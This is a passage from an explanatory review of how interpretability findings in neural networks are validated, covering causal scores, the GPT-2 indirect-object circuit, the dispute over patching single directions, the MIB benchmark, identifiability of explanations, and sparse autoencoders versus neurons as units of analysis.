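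*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several refusal directions that differ geometrically but have similar effects on how often a model refuses. They differ more in the style of refusal they produce, such as citing a policy, asking for clarification or deflecting more softly. The claim that adding such a direction increases refusals is therefore better supported than the claim that refusal has only one direction.

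Independent checks like Leung's are still uncommon, so researchers are organising them. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a project that aims to publish open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place.

### Why unstable does not mean wrong

An explanation that changes a lot after a small change in the input may still be accurate. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on the value of one feature. Two almost identical inputs, with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature, may go down different branches, where the tree uses entirely different features. Correct explanations for the two inputs then have to differ. *ExSum* concludes that stability generally conflicts with correctness, although erratic behaviour is harder for people to understand.

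Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. Someone debugging an image classifier wants to know whether it reacts to background noise, so the explanation should include the noise. Someone using the classifier to learn about the objects in the images needs to know which features it uses consistently, and may want an explanation that is more stable than the classifier.

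Stability is also easy to achieve without any accuracy. A method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would be perfectly stable and worthless. Smoothing moves a method some way towards this extreme. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the ratio used by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is at most

G / (2σ)

for SmoothGrad, where G is the largest gradient of the function and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Doubling the noise halves this limit. But with σ = 0.2, SmoothGrad gives the toy network a gradient of about 1.04 at x1 = 0.49 and 0.96 at x1 = 0.51. These values are stable, and each is a fair average over the surrounding inputs, but the true gradients are 2 and 0.

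When only the seed or the scoring procedure changes, the network stays the same, so any disagreement must come from the method. Even then, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can both be partly right, just as two surveyors can map the same land using different axes. But their disagreement refutes the claim that either has found the network's only correct set of features. Recurrence across seeds is evidence only that a feature is not an accident of one run, but other scores can miss this information. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, language models could still describe many of the features accurately, but few recurred from one seed to another.

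A result that is stable under one kind of change may not be stable under another. The Quora questions that most strongly activate BERT's neuron 221 suggest that it simply detects questions about songs. Repeating the search for these questions returns the same ones every time, so a second collection of text is needed to show that this interpretation is wrong.

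## Causal tests of inner components

A method can find the same feature on every run even if that feature has no effect on the network's output. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a model may compute its answer without using the tokens that researchers read from an activation with the logit lens.

In an intervention, a researcher changes only one component, so any difference in the output comes from that change. It is harder to infer from this difference how the network normally behaves.

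### Scores for causal claims

Barez and colleagues define three scores for a set of components S. M measures performance on the behaviour under study, such as the correct answer's lead in logits, averaged over many prompts.

necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(intact)

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

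Suppose M is 4.0 in the intact network, 1.0 after a researcher ablates S, and 3.2 with S alone. The necessity of S is then 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75, and its sufficiency is 3.2/4.0 = 0.8. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing both scores with those of random sets of the same size. If random sets score about 0.05 for necessity and 0.1 for sufficiency, the size of S does not explain its high scores. But if S contains half of the network, random halves might score nearly as well.

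Ablating S reduces M by 3.0. If it also changes two control behaviours by 0.5 each, specificity is 3.0/4.0 = 0.75. Adding ten more control behaviours that change by 0.5 each would lower specificity to 3.0/9.0 = 0.33, so the score means little without the list of controls.

Two further scores measure how much a replacement restores. Loss recovery applies to methods that rebuild activations, such as SAEs:

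loss recovery = (L_rebuilt − L_ablated) / (L_intact − L_ablated),

where L is the model's prediction error. Counterfactual effect recovery applies to patching from prompt x2 into prompt x1:

recovery = average of [M(x1 with S from x2) − M(x1)] / [M(x2) − M(x1)].

For both ratios, 1 means full recovery and 0 means none, but the ratios can be misleading. If the error is 3.0 for the intact model and 3.4 with rebuilt activations, loss recovery is 0.9 when ablation raises the error to 7.0 but only 0.6 when a gentler ablation raises it to 4.0, even though the SAE is equally good.

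Counterfactual recovery becomes misleading when M barely differs between the two prompts. Suppose that patching recovers 4 points of a 5-point difference in M in each of nine pairs of prompts. In a tenth pair, M differs by only 0.1 and patching lowers it by 2, which gives a ratio of −20. The average ratio across the ten pairs is then −1.28. Dividing the average change by the average difference would give a more sensible 0.75. Barez and colleagues mention a recent alternative that always stays between 0 and 1.

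Necessity and sufficiency have a similar weakness, because they divide by M without subtracting what a useless network would score. If M is the probability of picking the right one of two names, guessing scores 0.5, so even an empty set of components could have a sufficiency of 0.5.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used interventions to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, the indirect object. They tested the model on 100,000 prompts generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. Other prompts and ways of scoring can give lower figures, such as the 79.7% accuracy in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*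 (2026).

The proposed algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues attribute it to 26 attention heads of seven kinds:

| Kind of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attends to the first and passes on its position |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
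| Induction | At the second "John", uses that copied information to find the same place and passes on its position |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the prompt, uses the position signal to steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the end of the prompt, attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Raises the score of "Mary" if the name movers are ablated |

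They found these heads by path patching, working backwards from the output. Path patching replaces one head's output with its value from a prompt containing three unrelated names, but only along direct routes to a chosen target. Routes through other heads keep their original values. If the correct name's lead falls, the head affects the target directly.

When the target was the final logits, replacing any of three heads greatly reduced the lead, and replacing either of two others increased it. To test whether the three heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

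An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token, and attends most where the two match best. Path patching into the name movers' queries revealed the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing the inputs of those heads led to the duplicate token and induction heads, and then to the previous token heads.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name "John" or the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated these possibilities with prompts that changed one and kept the other. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more. Patching a different position into the duplicate token and induction heads produced at least 88% of the drop in the lead caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in different names at the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

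### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit against three criteria. F is the average lead of the correct name, M is now the full model, and C is the model with every head outside the circuit ablated.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.
- Completeness requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit.
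- Minimality requires that, for every head in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing the head after K changes the score noticeably.

In the toy network with x1 = 1, a circuit with only h1 is faithful because it outputs 1, as the network does. If a researcher removes h1 from both, the circuit outputs 0 but the network still outputs 1 because of h2, so the circuit is incomplete. The pair h1 and h2 is complete. It is also minimal in this sense, because once h2 is gone, removing h1 changes the output from 1 to 0. A minimal circuit can therefore include backup parts under this definition.

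The name circuit's lead was 0.46 logits smaller than the model's, so it kept 87% of the original lead. Every head passed the minimality test, although the weakest changed the score by only about 1% of the original lead. Completeness was harder to test because 26 heads have too many subsets to try them all. Tests on random subsets and on whole kinds of head found no large gaps, but a search that built up the worst subset one component at a time found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The subsets found by this search mostly mixed several kinds of head and had no obvious interpretation.

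A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 logits of the model, closer than the full circuit. It would be the better circuit if judged on faithfulness alone, but it failed even the easier completeness tests. It probably scored well because it omits both heads that raise the lead and heads that lower it, so the errors partly cancel.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should make it choose the wrong one more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the right name, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, John, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have found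 these prompts without the circuit, but the experiment still confirmed a prediction that could have been wrong.

The circuit's discoverers acknowledged that it has gaps. It covers only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer does little harm, but ablating all of them together makes the model unable to do the task.

Later work has also revised the account of what each head does. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that three of the S-inhibition heads fit the position signal best and the fourth fits the signal for the name itself. Selected directions within the heads separated the signals even better. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trained a direction to carry the position signal and patched it between prompts. No single head in the most important layer was enough to switch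 the model's answer. The two heads that the original study had identified there mattered most, but together they switched the answer less than 20% of the time. The signal seems to be spread over more heads than the table of roles suggests, although a head can contribute to an answer without being able to switch it alone.

### Replacement values and backup heads

Interventions support a causal claim only under certain assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for activation patching: the chosen components account for all causal routes, patching does not activate a dormant parallel route, and the metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating such assumptions. They report the same for a set of 30 papers, but their coders saw only the titles, abstracts and publication details of these, which could hardly show what the main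 text contains. They also criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumption that the circuit covers every causal route, but the completeness tests examined this, and the published result was that it does not.

The replacement value determines what an ablation removes. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, probably because later components rely on a head's usual average output. They instead used averages from prompts with three different names. One name occurs twice in every original prompt, so averages from those prompts would have kept that information.

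Mueller and colleagues note that the replacement prompt partly defines the task. If it has a random name in place of the original, the experiment tests for components that shift the model's output toward the correct name over a random one. That is a different question from how the model distinguishes Mary from John. Such details can also change a circuit's score, as described in the section on stability.

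Replacing a unit's activation with its average can put the network in a state that no input produces. For example, a unit that is always 0 or 1 might be set to 0.5. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless cases from harmful ones, such as interventions that activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can still affect the output. Patching in activations from a real prompt gives each patched component a value that occurs naturally, though the combination of patched and unpatched components may still be unnatural.

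Backup heads cause the opposite error by making an important component look unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the heads that contribute most directly to the answer, the lead fell by only 5%, a necessity of about 0.05. Path patching to the logits avoids this problem because it measures a head's direct contribution before later heads can compensate. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout during training, which favors redundancy. Four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, which fits the later argument that such heads do not suddenly switch on.

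### Patching a single direction

Researchers can also patch a single direction in activation space and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, a is the original activation and b is the activation from another prompt, the patched activation is

a + (v·b − v·a)·v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected output by a route the network does not normally use. In their example, a network with input x has three hidden units, p = x, q = 0 and r = x, and its output is 2q + r, which therefore equals x. The unit p is not connected to the output, and q is dormant, meaning it never varies on real inputs but would affect the output if it did.

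Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. Patching r gives the hidden units (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching the direction halfway between p and q gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. This happens because p differs between the two inputs, and the patch moves part of that difference into q, which affects the output. Judging by the output alone, a researcher could conclude that this direction carries x to the output.

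Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Here, the hypothesis was that the direction encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched in the residual stream after the S-inhibition heads and in a nearby MLP that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect the rest of the model.

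| What they patched | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, part the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average. The residual direction kept nearly all its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name movers do not read. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. After replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, they found an MLP direction with a stronger effect.

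They report the same problem for facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching one MLP direction can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed. They also show that a popular method of editing facts by slightly changing one MLP's weights is roughly equivalent to intervening on a single direction. This could explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

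### The reply

Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and think these directions reveal how networks represent information. They argue that even the accepted direction, r, fails the proposed test. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 along this vector, the output rises only to 1.8.

This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, although the patching formula requires a length of 1. Lengthening the vector to 1 restores the full output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss worse. The direction between p and q also restores the full output, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. The test therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the bad one here. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating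 the hidden layer's axes can swap the roles of the two directions. The test is much more informative in GPT-2, because the MLP there has 768 output dimensions.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also object to the choice of metric. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% reduction in the lead without changing any answer. That is correct, but GPT-2's lead in this task is large, and a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size could change the answer.

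The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may simply make the model return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on new ones. In the experiment on names, Makelov and colleagues did test on new names, objects and templates.

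The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, they switched 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP. Like the other group, they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. The main warning still holds after their reply, because a successful patch along a trained direction did not show that the layer normally carries the signal. Patching the whole layer and repeating the search with random weights both exposed this problem.

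### How methods score on shared benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks include the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For circuits, the benchmark calculates

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the one that the replacement prompt calls for, and "empty" means that every component is ablated. It calculates f for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. One score is the average distance between f and 1, so 0 is best.

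| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes (no intervention) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not run |
| Gradient estimate of patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Estimate with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The methods that estimate the effects of interventions do far better than random circuits. Patching each connection separately did badly on Qwen, although it should be the most accurate method. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because they ran it on too few examples, since it is slow, and because testing connections one at a time misses their joint effects. They also trained a model with a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. Separate patching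 scored 0.28, random ranking scored 0.44, and the best method, another version of integrated gradients, scored 0.81.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB and concludes that there was no clear winner. One entry resampled the training data and discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples. For names, it scored 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.01 on Qwen, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it scored 0.45, worse than an existing method's 0.09. Another entry combined several methods and did best on a second score, the average of f. It scored 2.43 on GPT-2, which means that its circuits preferred the correct answer more than twice as strongly as the whole model did. A method with such a score may be good at finding components that help, but its circuits do not accurately model the original network.

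Other benchmarks test whether a method can isolate one variable. *RAVEL* (2024) uses facts about entities such as cities and, like the causal editing test for SAEs, checks whether changing one fact leaves the others unchanged. The original study compared five families of methods on Llama2-7B, and a version of DAS trained on several objectives at once did best.

MIB includes part of this test. The table shows the percentage of correct outcomes on Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Only half of the questions concern the variable the intervention targets, so an intervention that never changed an answer would still score about 50%.

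| What the intervention changes | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Selected SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| DAS directions | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |

The last row comes from the 2025 competition. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons on this task or on most of MIB's other tasks. DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions for the variable being tested, while an SAE learns its features independently of the test. The result is therefore evidence against using SAEs to locate a known variable, but weaker evidence about their ability to reveal unexpected ones.

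Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method might learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model, much as a powerful probe can learn its task. The simple version in the table did about as well as a more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring, but they still call for more controls.

Even trained methods can score poorly. In one arithmetic test, researchers patch the carried digit from 30 + 47, which is 0, into 17 + 25. If the model adds as people do on paper, its answer should change from 42 to 32. On Gemma-2 2B, no method did better than chance, and on Llama-3.1 8B, the best existing method averaged only 54%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the carried digit in a way the methods cannot detect, or may not use one at all.

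## Whether the evidence singles out one explanation

Two explanations can pass the same causal tests and still describe different mechanisms. For example, a capped sum and a maximum both fit the result of every intervention in the toy network's table. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of identifiability. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of standards.

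The worry about identifiability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Several explanations of a network's behaviour pass every test that researchers apply.
2. These explanations disagree about the mechanism.
3. Passing the tests therefore does not establish the mechanism.

The first premise depends on the tests, so better tests could make it false. The second is false if the explanations differ only in their level of detail.

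### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The network's activations must correspond to the algorithm's intermediate steps, and changing a step must have the same effect in both.

Consider a network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on:

h = x1 + x2, g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), y = h − 2g

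A researcher suspects that it first works out whether at least one input is on (OR) and whether both are on (AND), and then answers "true" if OR is true and AND is false. The test has four steps:

1. Map the activations to the algorithm's variables. Here, OR is true when h is above 0.5, AND is true when g is 1, and the answer is "true" when y is above 0.5.
2. Run the network and the algorithm on one input.
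3. In both, replace one variable with its value from another input.
4. Check whether the two answers agree.

Suppose both inputs are on, so h = 2 and g = 1, and the researcher replaces AND with its value from a run with both inputs off. In the algorithm, OR is still true but AND is now false, so the answer is "true". In the network, y = 2 − 0 = 2, which also counts as "true". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same answer, and here it is 100%.

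The test can also reject an algorithm. Another way to compute XOR is to check for "x1 without x2" and "x2 without x1", and output "true" if either holds. If we run this algorithm with only x1 on, but replace the value of "x1 without x2" with its value from a run with only x2 on, both variables are false and the algorithm outputs "false". But the two inputs produce identical hidden activations in the network (h = 1, g = 0), so swapping any of them between the runs cannot change the network's output from "true".

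In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers then use a reversible function φ to convert the activations into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the main method in the dispute over patching single directions, normally restricts φ to a linear function such as a rotation.

### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

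Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list the possible circuits. They looked for explanations in two ways.

They first ran every circuit by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, which came to 535.8 on average and about 45,500 in total. They then started from algorithms instead, testing two of the 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates within the network's depth. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

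Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model performs many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but it is also vastly larger, which might increase it.

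The circuit counts probably make the problem look worse than it is, because a circuit only had to reproduce the answers by itself. In the toy network, h1 alone, h2 alone and the pair would all pass this test for inputs of 0 and 1, but only the pair is complete. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that does nothing. The 159 mappings are better evidence for the first premise, since they passed tests based on interventions. They also support the second premise, because the explanations that passed included two different algorithms.

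### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, provided that four conditions hold. The most important is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. The others are that the set of possible inputs is countable, each layer can produce every output, and the network has enough neurons in a suitable order to hold the algorithm's variables.

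The first condition matters because it means the activations identify the input. A flexible enough φ can then determine which inputs took part in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The XOR network with h and g does not meet this condition, which is why the test could reject one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models nearly meet it.

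Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such functions can be learned in practice. One experiment used Pythia models and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm checks whether the person giving something is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. With a nonlinear φ, they reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model they used, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect results throughout training. With a linear φ, the score roughly followed the model's own performance.

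A powerful φ does not always succeed. In a task that compares two pairs of vectors, one algorithm scored only about 50% with every kind of φ that Sutter and colleagues tried. They suspect that even their nonlinear φ was too small.

These results do not undermine causal abstraction with a linear φ in the same way, but its conclusions then depend on the assumption that networks store variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this assumption because the linear results follow the model's performance, but they admit that they cannot justify it formally. Some variables may require a nonlinear φ, but such a φ can also perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network, a problem that also arose with powerful probes.

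Testing on new kinds of input provides a partial check. The nonlinear φ worked on new sentences when the names in them had appeared in training, but accuracy was low when they had not. Testing it only on sentences with names from training would not have revealed this.

### Sparse autoencoder features as units

An explanation also depends on the units a researcher uses to describe the network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) would find such a set.

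To test completeness, Leask and colleagues took features from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one. If a feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the activations, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. For GPT-2 Small, they compared SAEs with 1,536 and 768 features and counted two features as similar if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the larger SAE, 657 features (43%) had no similar feature in the smaller one, including one that responds to "make sure".

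In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same project, Bussmann and Leask (2024) report that 628 of these 657 features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction when added one at a time. Most of the larger SAE's other features made it worse, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice. They give about 35% as the general share of new features in a larger SAE, and say they chose the 0.7 threshold "somewhat arbitrarily". The exact share therefore means little, but the improvement in reconstruction is good evidence that the smaller SAE was incomplete.

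Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this result. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a similar feature in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose found much less overlap between seeds, but they required one-to-one matches in both the encoder and the decoder.

A larger SAE may also combine features that a smaller one represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can use one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two features. An SAE with nine features can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. SAE training rewards having few active features, so it favours using one feature per combination, even though "blue square" is not a basic unit.

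Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

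### Neurons as units

A network has only one set of neurons, so a researcher who uses them as units of analysis need not choose the size or seed of an SAE. Many researchers gave up on this approach because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that they gave up too soon.

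Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks that most of those that seem to mix functions do so because a neuron's role grows during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also reports that almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier that provided much of the early evidence for neurons with mixed functions. He reports that this share rose to 99–100% after improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data.

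Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. For example, someone could reasonably say the "do it yourself" neuron has one job or two.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small networks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents describe neurons in words. Using these descriptions, a language model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated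 roles.

Work from Anthropic's fellows programme also supports the use of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps to produce "John" for two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompt: those about the password cracker John the Ripper and those about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

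That figure concerns single occasions, so a neuron could still have unrelated roles on different inputs. It also depends on the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that noisy gradients distort this lens and developed an improved version.

Critics have mostly questioned how far the results generalise. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, points out that Goodfire's ablation figures come from one model. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining one token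 could therefore mean describing hundreds of thousands of them. The critique did not test the claim that 90% of neuron halves have one main function.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the techniques work on companies' unpublished architectures. The post also draws attention to the choice of prompts, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

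The evidence for neurons is strong enough to make them a serious alternative to SAEs, at least in the models studied. But being easy to describe does not make them the only correct units. In BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated random directions seemed as coherent as those for neurons. A single neuron can also have two accurate descriptions, one of what activates it and one of what it adds. The automated description of what activates the "John" neuron does not mention John, which is what the neuron adds.

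### Unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that researchers could make such ambiguities easier to see by stating what their causal claims assume, for instance that a patch did not work through a dormant route. Researchers cannot confirm that assumption from the size of the patch's effect.

None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's audit had a section for the assumptions behind its causal claims, but six discussed some of them elsewhere. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and another three partly did so. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and one person classified them all, so the counts do not show how common the practice is.

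Lin and Liu's larger audit of 30 papers found no such section either, but it covered only abstracts and publication details. The two coders agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging whether the researchers had disclosed their assumptions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The audit counted either 19 or 26 papers that used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The ten full texts are therefore better evidence than the larger set, and they suggest that assumptions are more often scattered or incomplete than missing entirely.

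Lin and Liu recommend a section in which researchers number their assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate. A good section would help readers see which alternative explanations the experiments had not excluded, although it would not narrow the explanations to one.

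### Replies and the decisions they support

Some researchers would break ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Simplicity is a sensible reason to reject a φ that effectively looks up the right answer for each input. But in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, it did not narrow the explanations to one, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Networks also don't have to use the simplest mechanism, as the redundant unit h2 in the toy network shows.

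Simplicity is useful for deciding which hypothesis to test first, but it does not justify removing the parts of a network that the simplest explanation leaves out. In the toy network, h1 alone reproduces the output for inputs of 0 and 1, but deleting h2 would change the output at x1 = 0.3 from 0.6 to 0.3.

Another reply is that several descriptions can be true at different levels. The XOR network can be described as logic (OR but not AND) or as arithmetic (count the inputs that are on, then subtract 2 if both are on). The arithmetic gives the exact output, and the logic follows from it. This reply explains many differences between small and large SAEs, but not most of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues found, because they fixed the level of description in advance.

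The evidence therefore supports choosing an SAE to suit the task, as Leask and colleagues recommend. A broad chemistry feature may be enough to flag conversations about chemistry, while a question about one element may need a larger SAE. But if one SAE has no feature for a concept, that doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since a larger SAE might have one.

The third reply is that an explanation only needs to make correct predictions or let people control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers state the purpose in advance. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. A company could use such a detector on text like that in the tests without settling whether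 neurons are the right units.

An explanation's correct predictions are less reassuring when the network may receive inputs unlike those tested. Describing the toy network as a capped sum or as a maximum makes no difference if its inputs are always 0 or 1, but it can matter if an input might be 0.3. A developer who wants to rule out every route to a harmful output faces the same problem, because explanations that agree on all the tested prompts may disagree about an untested one.

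## Whether an explanation helps anyone do something

An explanation is useful if someone can do a task better with it than with the best simpler method. To measure this, researchers need a task with a known answer, such as finding a flaw they planted in a network. They also need to compare the explanation fairly with that simpler method, because a heatmap that helps an engineer find a fault adds nothing if a list of the network's mistakes would have helped just as much.

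### Measuring the gain

Barez and colleagues define two scores, where P stands for probability:

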